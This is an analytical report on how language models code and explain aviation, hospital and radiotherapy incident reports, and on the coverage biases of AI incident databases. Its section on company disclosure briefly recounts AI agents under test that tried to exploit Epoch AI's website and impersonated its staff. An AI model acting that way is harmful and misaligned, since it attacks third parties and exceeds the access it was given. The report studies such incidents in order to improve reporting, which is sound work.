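
ChatGPT's synopses were mostly similar to those of NASA's analysts, as measured with embeddings. The similarity scores tended to rise with the length of the analyst's synopsis (a correlation of 0.25 to 0.50, depending on the software), so a high score partly reflected length. Similarity is also a poor measure of accuracy. In one synopsis, ChatGPT expanded the abbreviation RON as "routine overnight" instead of "remain overnight", repeating the reporter's mistake.

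When ChatGPT assigned a human factor, NASA's analysts had assigned the same one 61% of the time. Most often, the two disagreed because ChatGPT assigned no factor. Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency among the analysts. In an earlier study the paper cites, six trained annotators coded 400 reports each and often disagreed with one another.

ChatGPT attributed 5,877 incidents to flight crews, 1,971 to air traffic control, 805 to ground personnel and 738 to maintenance. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has no field for responsibility, so the researchers had no labels to check these attributions against. They read about 1% of the reports and judged ChatGPT's reasons to be well founded.

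These totals don't show who causes most incidents. The researchers chose only reports whose primary problem NASA had coded as human factors, so the sample left out incidents that NASA attributed mainly to equipment, weather or airspace design. Pilots also write most ASRS reports, and immunity gives them an incentive to describe their own errors. ChatGPT could therefore have named flight crews most often even if another group caused more incidents. Checking its reasons against the narratives would not reveal this, because a reason can fit a narrative that is incomplete.

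### Scoring hazards by precedent

Mascia and colleagues built HaGen, a scenario generator, to help analysts think of dangerous combinations that nobody has listed. Gaps in ASRS matter more for this purpose than for coding reports, because analysts most need the combinations that are missing.

Each scenario comes with a plausibility score, which measures how far its proposed causes have a precedent in past reports. For a scenario with p causes and an outcome t, the score is

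π = δ₁/C(p,1) + δ₂/C(p,2) + … + δₚ/C(p,p)

Here C(p,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the p causes, and δₖ is how many of those groups appear with the outcome t in at least one past report. Each term is between 0 and 1, so the highest possible score is p. The paper also presents a second formula as equivalent, but it gives different values. The paper's worked example is also impossible, because it assumes that causes a and b have occurred together with the outcome but that b has never occurred with it.

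With two causes, only four situations are possible:

| Precedents in past reports with the same outcome | Score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Neither cause | 0 |
| One of the causes | 0.5 |
| Each cause, but never both together | 1 |
| Both causes together | 2 |

Mascia and colleagues intend the score to ignore how often a combination appears, because they distinguish plausibility from probability. This removes one distortion, since a combination with 200 reports gets no more credit than a combination with one. But it makes the difference between one report and none very large. If two causes already have separate precedents, a single report that mentions both doubles the score.

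Suppose some ASRS reports describe crews taking evasive action on a night approach and others describe crews doing so after missing a radio call, but none mentions both. A scenario that combines them scores 1 out of 2. The combination may be rare. Crews may also have failed to notice the danger or chosen not to report it. Or they may have died, in which case the event would be in the accident files instead. The score is the same in every case, so a combination can get a lower score because it is deadly.

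The researchers used a random sample of ASRS, so a combination can also lack a precedent by chance. After removing unusable records and setting aside a fifth for testing, they had 7,971 reports. If precedents come only from those reports, and the sample came from a database as large as the 254,126 narratives that Matthews searched for resilient behaviour, a combination that appears in 20 ASRS reports has a 53% chance of having no precedent. Using the whole database would fix this, but it would not help with events that nobody reported.

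The score has more influence in an improved version, HaGen+. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly modifies sets of causes and keeps those that score highest, and the language model only writes the narrative. Each set must differ from past events, but only slightly by default. The search therefore moves towards combinations whose parts have already appeared in reports.

The researchers tested HaGen with three small models, with and without fine-tuning, and with either no worked examples in the prompt or three. Each of these 12 set-ups wrote 20 scenarios for each of ten outcomes. A scenario failed if, for example, it broke the required format or had the wrong outcome. The researchers measured the realism of the rest by comparing each scenario with the closest of 1,993 held-out reports. They took all the coded factors in either the scenario or the report and calculated the share that the two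 did not have in common. A distance of 0 means identical factors, and 1 means no overlap. The best of the three models was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Fine-tuned? | Worked examples | Failed scenarios | Average distance from closest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 4% | 0.80 |
| No | 3 | 13% | 0.54 |
| Yes | 0 | 97% | 0.44 |
| Yes | 3 | 12% | 0.58 |

The set-up that looks most realistic by this measure produced only five correct scenarios out of 200, so the researchers sensibly chose a set-up with three examples and no fine-tuning. Its factors were about as close to real reports as those from older methods that produce no narrative, and closer than random combinations were. HaGen+ produced no failures, and the realism of its narratives varied much less.

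By this test, a tool for suggesting new hazards scores highest when its scenarios resemble old ones. Mascia and colleagues call the test conservative because a scenario can be plausible without resembling any past report, and they note that expert ratings could identify such cases. But the test can also overrate a scenario, because it compares the factors and the narrative with past reports separately. A scenario could score well on both even if its factors contradicted its narrative, as they do in the paper's sample record.

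The test did not cover some of the most serious events. Although the researchers prompted for "a description of a plane crash", none of the ten outcomes was a crash or aircraft damage. They included a diversion, a cancelled flight and an alert from air traffic control. To keep prompts short, the researchers also removed the fields that describe a second aircraft, reasoning that incidents with several aircraft are rare. HaGen therefore has no coded fields for the helicopter in an encounter like those at Reagan National. The researchers acknowledge that ASRS over-represents hazards that people noticed and survived, and that this affects both the scenarios and their evaluation.

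### Finding causes in accident reports

NTSB accident reports have fewer gaps of this kind because they are written by investigators and don't depend on a pilot volunteering. In November 2026, Nanyonga and colleagues tested SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 300 NTSB narratives from 2000 to 2020. Three reviewers had marked 3,763 items, such as events, hazards and consequences, and 467 links between them. They could mark only what the narratives stated. The researchers withheld the NTSB's separate statement of probable cause from both the reviewers and the model.

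They measured performance with the F1 score, which penalises both missed items and wrong ones:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct items, FP the number of wrong ones and FN the number the model missed. In its best run, SmolLM2 scored 32%, with 855 correct items, 681 wrong ones and 2,908 missed. It did much worse on links, where its best score was 7%, with 26 correct links out of 281. Most connections in a causal map built from this output would be wrong.

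A stronger model reads better. On 35 of the narratives, Qwen3-8B scored up to 51% on items and 35% on links, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than either. But the SmolLM2 results also show how a single score can hide a bias in the causes a model reports. The model received four worked examples with each narrative. In one run the examples were always the same, and in another the software picked the four most similar to the narrative from a pool of 12. The published precision and recall imply the following totals:

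| Type of factor | Marked by the reviewers | Listed by the model, fixed examples | Listed by the model, chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 212 | 188 (32 correct) | 48 (7 correct) |
| Technical | 154 | 1 (correct) | None correct |
| Environmental | 394 | 2 (1 correct) | 49 (28 correct) |

With the fixed examples, human factors made up 98% of the factors the model listed in these categories, compared with 28% in the reviewers' reading. The fixed examples contained four human factors, one environmental factor and no technical ones. With examples chosen to suit each narrative, the model listed about as many environmental factors as human ones. The researchers did not vary the mix of factors in the examples independently, so they do not claim that it caused the difference. Although the two runs had nearly the same overall F1 (31.5% and 32.3%), they would give a safety manager very different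 impressions of why aircraft crash.

The reviewers' labels, which serve as the answer key, are uncertain too. Before discussion, the reviewers often disagreed about whether a narrative contained any environmental factor. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.46 for environmental factors and 0.86 for technical ones, where 1 is perfect agreement.

SmolLM2 also had to quote the passage that supported each item, which makes its output easier to check. In the run with chosen examples, 59% of the quotations appeared word for word in the narrative. Checking for exact matches can catch an invented quotation, but not a real one unrelated to the item.

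Another way to limit fabrication is to make a model answer from a structured database. In *Building Trust in the Skies*, Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues (2026) turned 68,681 NTSB accident records from January 1990 to November 2025 into a knowledge graph, a database that stores items such as aircraft and accidents and the links between them. A language model translates the user's question into a database query, and a model then writes an answer from the results. The researchers evaluated whether the graph reflected the structure of the NTSB's data, the queries were valid and the answers came only from the retrieved records.

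In one published example, a user asks about Boeing flights at Los Angeles, and the system replies that the retrieved records don't give the location or the manufacturer. That reply is more useful than a guess, but the system can detect only empty fields in the records it has, so it would miss any event that was never recorded.

### Coding medication errors

Krifors and colleagues studied a Swedish region where more than 500 people had coded 75,000 incident reports inconsistently. The researchers wanted OpenAI's o4-mini to identify which reports described a medication error. When they first showed it examples of existing codes, its answers matched the manual coding only about 50% of the time. With written rules, they matched about 75% of the time.

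The researchers then added the informal knowledge of experienced hospital pharmacists to the prompt. They used a second prompt to criticise each classification, and pharmacists reviewed the disputed cases and used them to refine the instructions. This approach is promising for any corpus with unreliable codes, because the model follows the experts' rules instead of imitating hundreds of inconsistent coders.

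For the final test, two pharmacists classified 200 new reports. The model agreed with them on 192, or 96% (95% confidence interval 92% to 98%). The article calls this expert-level performance, but it does not state how many of the 200 were medication errors, so the 96% is hard to interpret. If the sample resembled the region's reports overall, in which 5% to 6% are medication errors, always answering "no" would score about 94% or 95%. The article also refers to the sample as medication error reports, and if most of them were, a model that always answered "yes" would score well too.

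The model also had to identify the type of error, such as prescribing, dispensing or administration. It agreed with the pharmacists on 153 of the 200 reports, or 76.5%. This harder test is a better measure of the model's value to a hospital, which needs to know whether to look for problems in the pharmacy or at the bedside.

The system produces six answers for each report. It could refer reports with a 3–3 or 4–2 split to a person and accept the rest without review. This would catch reports on which the model's answers vary, but not mistakes that it makes every time. Errors in the test included misreading the name of a sales catalogue as a drug. Even a perfect classifier could sort only the errors that staff reported.

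### Explaining radiotherapy incidents

In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) gave four models a more demanding task. The models received event descriptions from 19 published cases in the US incident reporting system for radiotherapy and had to identify the root causes and suggest actions. A national expert panel's analysis of the cases served as the answer key.

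Five medical physicists, two per case, rated the models' output against the panel's without knowing which model had written which output.

| Model | Its causes that matched the panel's | Share of the panel's causes that it found | Its causes that physicists judged correct | Ratings that found unsupported claims | Quality of solutions, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 80% | 92% | 11% | 4.79 |
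| GPT-4o | 70% | 75% | 88% | 32% | 4.42 |
| Grok 3 | 61% | 72% | 82% | 29% | 4.50 |
| o3 | 66% | 69% | 77% | 61% | 4.08 |

The differences in the first two columns of percentages could be due to chance, but o3 made unsupported claims significantly more often than the others. Wang and colleagues considered most of these claims minor, such as an explanatory detail that the description did not justify, though they did not formally measure severity. Newer models have since surpassed all four models.

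The physicists approved many causes that the panel had not listed. The panel's analyses were not exhaustive, so the models may have found real causes it missed. But a cause can also seem right to an expert simply because it is common in such incidents. Someone would have to interview the staff or inspect the equipment logs to find out whether it was present in a particular incident, so the study could not distinguish correct explanations from merely plausible ones.

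One case exposed a flaw in the scoring. A model declined to produce a root cause analysis and therefore failed every measure. On review, the experts agreed with the refusal because the event was a routine alert during daily imaging, with no harm and no workflow failure. The other three models gave explanations that the description did not adequately support. A hospital that chose a model by these scores would favour one that finds a cause in every report, even when nothing went wrong.

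The 19 cases were also easier than ordinary reports in some ways. They were public, so the panel's answers might have been in the models' training data. Wang and colleagues tried Gemini on two private cases and found the results satisfactory, but had no expert analysis to compare them with. The published descriptions may also contain clues to the causes, which would make the task closer to summarising than to investigating. Longer descriptions tended to produce slightly better results, so reports with little detail may lead to worse explanations as well as worse statistics.

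### Do models favour retraining staff?

A model's explanation of an incident influences what people do next. A manager will probably retrain staff if the model attributes the incident to poor training, but may have a screen changed if the model identifies it as confusing. Safety specialists generally prefer design changes where possible, because even well-trained people make mistakes.

None of these studies measured which kind of action the models recommend most often. Wang and colleagues assessed whether the suggested solutions were reasonable, relevant and practical, and a recommendation to retrain staff can meet all three criteria. They did not count how many suggestions concerned training and how many concerned equipment, software or staffing.

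The 2023 ChatGPT study offers indirect evidence of a preference for training. ChatGPT assigned every human factor less often than NASA's analysts did, except "training/qualification", which it assigned more often. It rarely assigned "human–machine interface", the category that points most directly to equipment design. In one incident, someone had installed the wrong database in an aircraft's flight management system. NASA's analyst assigned human–machine interface and situational awareness, while ChatGPT assigned training. An airline could respond to the analyst's explanation by making the system display a warning, and to ChatGPT's by sending pilots on a course.

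Tikayat Ray and colleagues suggest that training problems may be more explicit in the narratives. They also class training as a systemic issue, which is reasonable because an airline decides how to train its pilots. So choosing training doesn't necessarily mean blaming the individual, but it still directs attention away from the equipment.

The wording of a prompt may also matter. On a single case, Wang and colleagues compared a one-sentence request with their detailed prompt, which followed professional guidelines. The model identified broad system failures when given the short prompt, while the detailed prompt produced more specific findings, including gaps in training about how the small bowel can move. The researchers considered this an improvement, and it may well be one, but the example suggests that the prompt can change the kind of remedy a hospital considers.

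This evidence is too limited to conclude that current models tend to recommend retraining staff. Researchers could test this with little effort by sorting the models' and the expert panel's suggestions for the 19 radiotherapy cases into training and changes to the system. The comparison would show whether models recommend retraining more often than experts do, but not which suggestions prevent incidents, because neither the models nor the panel had information about what happened after a hospital acted on them.

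### Tools in use at Delta and the FAA

According to IATA (2026), the airline trade association, Delta Air Lines already uses several such models every day to categorise safety reports, summarise narratives, remove personal information and identify elevated risks or trends. Delta's staff can also search the categorised reports through a chatbot. IATA's summary of the webinar where Delta presented this work also recommends A/B tests, which compare results with and without a precaution. These tests can provide evidence of a precaution's effect, which a collection of reports lacks.

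The FAA's work began with a prototype, which the United States described in *Leveraging Generative Pre-Trained Large Language Models to Support Data-Informed Safety Decision Making* (2024), a paper for an ICAO meeting in Bangkok. FAA experts draw a diagram of how an accident can develop and which barriers should stop it. A language model then reads a report, decides whether each of a series of statements about it is true, and uses the answers to trace the event's path through the diagram. It also gives a reason for each decision.

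To test the prototype, the FAA had a language model write fictional reports from known paths, then checked whether the prototype could recover those paths. Experts also reviewed a random sample of the prototype's decisions. The paper warns that a model may make assumptions when a report leaves out information. For example, if the narrative doesn't mention air traffic control, the model may give a wrong answer about whether controllers detected an aircraft on the wrong runway.

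Invented reports are a poor test for this problem because the model that writes them starts from a complete sequence of events and will tend to mention every step. A pilot writing a real report may not know what the controller noticed. Expert review is more likely to catch the error, provided the reviewers can mark a statement as impossible to judge from the report.

The FAA hopes to use the results to calculate how often accident precursors occur and how well barriers work. Reports alone cannot support either calculation, but the paper also proposes looking for the same precursors in data from normal flights. That could supply the missing counts for events that show up in flight data, such as a late descent, but not for a misunderstanding that leaves no trace there.

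By 2026, the FAA had developed a wider tool called ASIP. It is part of the new version of Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), the programme through which the FAA and the industry pool safety data. A US paper published by ICAO, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency*, says ASIP combines data from different sources to catch risks early. Its chatbot, "Ask ASIP", helps analysts query the data in ordinary language. The FAA's *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout* says the agency is still integrating AI into ASIAS and plans to keep airlines informed.

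When an analyst asks such a chatbot how often something happens, the chatbot should show whether its answer comes from reports or from an independent count, such as one based on radar.

In June 2026, the FAA also announced AI models that should identify locations with more problems than normal (Werner, 2026, *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*). The agency could then issue new guidance or invest in upgrades there. If the models rely on reports, they may identify the places where people report most readily.

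## What do databases of AI incidents record, and what do they miss?

Three collections of AI incidents are widely used: the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit; the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD); and the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). All three depend heavily on news coverage, whereas aviation and hospital reports usually come from someone who was present. The OECD and MIT also use language models to select or classify incidents, so a safety-advisory AI trained on their data would partly be learning from other models.

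### The AI Incident Database

Volunteers find most of the material. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, mainly news articles. Of these, 123 named contributors sent 4,932, an average of about 40 each, and anonymous contributors sent the rest. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some use keyword alerts or translation software. The most active are current or former editors of the database, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). A few people's interests can therefore strongly affect what the database contains.

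Under the AI Incident Database's guide for editors, an incident must be a specific event, involve harm beyond ordinary friction, and pass a "but-for" test, which normally means the harm would not have happened without the AI system. The database held 962 incidents in March 2025, and its home page listed incident number 1828 in mid-November 2026.

Which incidents get recorded depends heavily on where editors look. From May to July 2026, they added 148 incidents, 25 of them about political influence. Of those 25, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. The editor, Atherton (2026), describes in *AI Incident Roundup* noticing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, then deliberately searching older local coverage. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A model that counted incidents by country would make this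 mistake. The local press had already reported the incidents, and an equally thorough search in other countries might well find similar numbers.

Some records contain little evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 867* states that AI-generated airline reviews have increased by 189% since the release of ChatGPT. Its only source is a study by Originality.ai, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. The record describes a trend rather than a single event, and lists the people who posted the reviews as unknown. A language model has coded the cause as "AI" and the intent as "intentional". Someone looking for AI systems that deceive people on purpose would find this case among the results of a search for those two codes, although it involves people using a chatbot to write fake reviews.

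### The OECD's monitor

The OECD leaves most of this work to software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD analyses the roughly 1,000 events a day that have AI-related tags.
2. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, removes events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (it plausibly could) or unrelated.
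3. The models classify each article about an event in the same way. If most of the articles get a different label from the event, the event takes that label.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and codes details such as the country, type of harm and severity. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by the outlets' rankings in their own countries.
5. Software finds the ten existing summaries closest in meaning to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them describes the same event.

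In mid-November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The Monitor's methodology puts the number found each day at about 10 in one passage and about 30 in another.

Part of the difference comes from duplication. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that the software is likely to treat later articles as separate events. A fatal crash that leads to an investigation, a lawsuit and a settlement over three years could produce four entries.

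The models also apply the OECD's definitions loosely. In one entry from November 2026, scammers in Greece imitated a couple's daughter with an AI-generated voice, but the mother noticed inconsistencies and locked the scammer in a room, and nobody lost any money. The model classified this as an incident because it counted attempted harm, but the OECD's definition requires actual harm, and most safety specialists would call the event a near miss.

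In another entry, a Microsoft outage disrupted email, meetings and the company's AI assistant for more than 12 hours. Microsoft denied that AI had caused the failure. The model's output mentioned the denial but still classified the outage as an AI incident, partly because it affected the assistant. A safety-advisory model trained on this record could learn that an AI malfunction had cut off governments and banks.

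Entries classified as hazards can be even further from a safety event. One is about a robotics company that failed to pay its staff after its chief executive borrowed $4.6 million from the company to buy a home. The model's stated reason for the classification was that a badly run company developing armed robots might cause harm later.

### Testing the coding in MIT's tracker

MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's records by type of risk, cause, severity of harm and risk level under the EU's AI Act. It does not collect incidents itself, so finding the same trend in both is not independent confirmation. Finding it in the OECD's monitor too is only slightly better evidence, since the monitor and the AI Incident Database probably draw on many of the same news stories.

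*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), written by the tracker's developer, estimates from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test. Two people with backgrounds in AI research separately coded 10 incidents, then discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus. The researchers compared eight models with this consensus.

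The two reviewers often disagreed about how serious an incident was. Their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Their agreement on the AI Act's risk levels was 0.56. Four of the eight models scored below zero there, which is worse than chance.

The researchers then asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' explanations and suggest clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five coding schemes. This result is weaker than it appears.

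The researchers improved the instructions using the same 10 incidents they used to measure the improvement, so the instructions may suit those incidents better than others. MIT plans to hold back a separate set for future tests.

The human baseline was also too easy to match, because MIT compared the reviewers with each other but the models with the consensus. If the reviewers disagree on 4 of 10 incidents and each persuades the other on 2, they agree with each other on 6 incidents, but each agrees with the consensus on 8. A model that agrees with the consensus on 6 would match the human baseline and still be less accurate than either reviewer.

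A larger and more recent test gives stronger evidence that models can code these records well. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to code incidents by risk type, who suffered the harm, where it arose and which organisations were responsible. On 100 incidents, the model agreed with a human coder at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. A second, smaller Claude model agreed with it well on risk type (0.88 to 0.90) but less consistently on who had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). Two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a person.

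Trends in the data can be unreliable even when incidents are classified accurately. MIT reports that incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness made up a shrinking share of the total from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving fraud and scams grew. The first share could have shrunk because AI systems became more dependable, or because deepfake scams attracted more coverage while failures stayed just as common.

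### Which harms reach the databases?

Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions that an AI incident must meet to appear in a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, a database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition.

The probabilities of passing each stage multiply, as they do for the steps between a pilot's mistake and a published ASRS report. If one kind of harm had a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages and another had a 50% chance, the database would capture 53% of the first kind (0.9⁶) but only 1.6% of the second (0.5⁶). If both kinds were equally common, it would hold about 34 records of the first for every record of the second.

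A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user easily gets into an incident database, because the user can post a screenshot and everyone can see that AI wrote it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. An applicant knows only that the bank refused a loan. Perhaps nobody will ever compare enough refusals to find the pattern, and the bank may replace the model without anyone outside knowing that it caused harm.

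AI incident databases often miss slow harm because they usually define an incident as a single event. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that harm that builds up over months or years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, rarely has an event that a database would record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, gives growing dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion as further examples. A database might record a child's suicide but probably not a child's gradual withdrawal from friends.

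None of those 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account. The descriptions all come from journalists, people involved in lawsuits, regulators and platforms. The people harmed often don't get to give their own account.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted the incidents in the AI Incident Database by the organisation that deployed the system. Tesla had the most with 39, followed by Facebook with 36, Google with 28, Amazon with 21 and OpenAI with 20. Together they account for more than a fifth of the total. These companies may cause a large share of the harm because they have so many customers, or journalists may report their incidents more often because the companies are famous. An analyst cannot separate these explanations without knowing how much people use each company's systems.

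News reports also rarely explain why a system failed. Since 2023 the AI Incident Database has tagged public responses from the companies involved, partly to get such details. But Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents had a response. A model trained on these records would learn far more about who was harmed and how people reacted than about what an engineer should change.

### More incidents, or more use?

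Recorded AI incidents have increased quickly. Booth (2026), in TIME, reports that the AI Incident Database's figures rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Three different changes could cause this:

recorded incidents = use × harm per use × reporting probability

The OECD also shows incidents as a share of all AI news events, and notes that this share has fallen even though incidents seem to be getting more attention. But the share only compares one kind of coverage with another, so it could fall without anything becoming safer, for example if newspapers published more stories about AI companies' stock prices.

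Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate use and harm separately for cases where chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated use from the number of people in the United States who use chatbots each week and OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They estimated harm from OpenAI's published tests of how often its models respond badly in such conversations. They assumed the models responded badly in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

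| Measure, United States | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | ×9.6 |
| Individual harms in those entries, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 4 | ×4 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
| Share of conversations with a bad response | 60% | 33% | ×0.6 |

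The estimates suggest that the problem grew by about 70%, because three times as many conversations took place but chatbots handled each one better. An analyst who counted database entries would conclude that it had become almost ten times worse. The entries mostly record physical harm, while the estimates count conversations, so dividing one by the other would not give the probability that a case is reported.

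The improvement per conversation is uncertain because the estimate applies one company's test results to every chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers, which may respond very differently. When the researchers allowed for errors in their inputs, they gave a 59% probability that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew, 10% that both had risen, and 32% that the data were inconclusive.

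If the bias in news coverage is constant, it cancels out when an analyst compares two years, which makes trends more reliable than totals. But coverage often changes. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the stories in its incident monitor into 14 themes and finds that some gain a larger share of coverage over time, some come and go, and others decline. After several highly publicised lawsuits about chatbots and suicide, a newspaper is probably more likely to report the next case.

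### What companies disclose

Companies that build and use AI systems often know about failures that journalists have not heard of. Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether some of this information reaches the public through reports to investors. US-listed companies must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements.

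One study merged three public collections of AI incidents, giving 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. For 1,901 of these, it could compare the companies' filings from before and after the event. In half of those cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about the type of harm that occurred in November 2024, when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. But no filing mentioned a risk comparable to another incident that month, when changes to Google's search algorithms cut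 traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

Adding company filings to an incident corpus would therefore do little to correct its shortage of reports on diffuse harms, and might make the imbalance worse. The gap could also be larger than the study found, because the study could only check the filings for incidents already in a public database.

A company that discloses possible harms can look worse than one that doesn't. OpenAI's statement about suicidal users became a record in the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many cases of harm each record described. Their total for chatbots and self-harm rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of the OpenAI record and another about harmful chatbot characters. As of May 2026, Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini. A model that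 ranked companies by recorded harm would rank OpenAI as far more harmful than Google, partly because OpenAI published its figures.

Disclosure matters even more for failures during testing, which the public has little chance of seeing. Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database began in late October 2026, when the firm Trajectory Labs was testing how AI agents behave. The agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. The first of three events happened without Epoch's approval or any warning from Trajectory.

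The incident is on record because Epoch published a report about it. Epoch studies AI, so it was unusually well placed to understand and explain what had happened. A small business with the same entries in its server logs might have assumed an ordinary attack by a person, or noticed nothing. The report does not name the models involved, because Epoch had not independently verified which they were. That was fair to the developers, but it means nobody can learn from the record whether one model is more prone to this behaviour than another.

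### Designing a better reporting system

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied how nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, collect incident reports. They identified seven choices that the designer of any such system has to make. Applied to NASA's system and the AI Incident Database, their framework gives the following picture:

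| Choice | Options | ASRS | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, staff, companies, outsiders; government or private bodies | Mostly aviation staff, to NASA | Mostly outsiders, to a nonprofit |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | All three |
| How far the risk developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly harm, some near misses |
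| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Open or anonymous |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and publication | Publication |

In this framework, a hazard is a flaw in a system, and a situation arises when the system is used in conditions where the flaw could cause trouble. For example, a chatbot's tendency to give wrong drug doses is a hazard, and a hospital creates a situation when it starts using the chatbot.

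Both systems are voluntary and have the same goal. They differ most in who reports, because AI companies' employees have no comparable channel to a trusted outside body. Wei and Heim call ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary systems run by a body that does not regulate the industry.

They advise against combining learning and accountability in one system, because the threat of a fine discourages people from volunteering what they know. They propose several systems instead, each for a different group. The reporting of collisions between wildlife and airliners shows how well this can work. One study estimated that the FAA received reports of 91% of these collisions, with at least 10 other systems contributing reports to the main one. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

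A bird strike is probably a favourable case for reporting, since it can leave visible damage and nobody has much reason to feel guilty. Most AI harms are harder to recognise. More reporting channels would help an engineer who notices a dangerous flaw or a chatbot user who receives terrible advice, but not a rejected loan applicant who has no idea that there is anything to report.

### Legal duties to report

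Governments have begun to require some reports from AI companies, but outsiders may never see them. Mengesha and colleagues summarised the rules as of May 2026:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
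| California, SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control, to the state |
| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Similar events, from January 2027 |

None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. The EU's reports go to different bodies, which have no duty to combine them. The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious, and the American laws are narrower still. A chatbot's bad advice to one suicidal user, for instance, would fall well short of a catastrophe. California must set up a channel for the public to report incidents, which could reveal events that a developer failed to notice.

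Mengesha and colleagues state that no other jurisdiction requires reports specific to AI. Wei and Heim, writing in November 2025, also list China and South Korea as requiring them. China's rules require AI services to report "illegal content" to the government. Some analysts may not count this as incident reporting, but that would not explain the disagreement about South Korea.

Under these laws, regulators could build a better incident corpus than anyone else has, with technical details that never appear in the news. It would have its own bias towards large developers and extreme events. Unless the regulators share it, outside developers of safety-advisory AI will have to keep using news-based collections.

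## How could AI analyses change later reports?

The model-assigned codes in the OECD's and MIT's data could create a feedback loop, in which one model's output changes the reports that later models learn from. This can also happen when models help people write reports, influence where people look for hazards, or write reports of events that never happened.

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a mathematical framework for such cases in *Performative Prediction*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) survey the later research in *Performative Prediction* and give two everyday examples. If a website predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that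 road and fill it up.

Safety advice can affect both how often incidents happen and how often people report them. A warning about a confusing taxiway could make pilots more careful, so fewer take a wrong turn, but it could also prompt more of those who do to file a report. The number of reports might then rise or fall.

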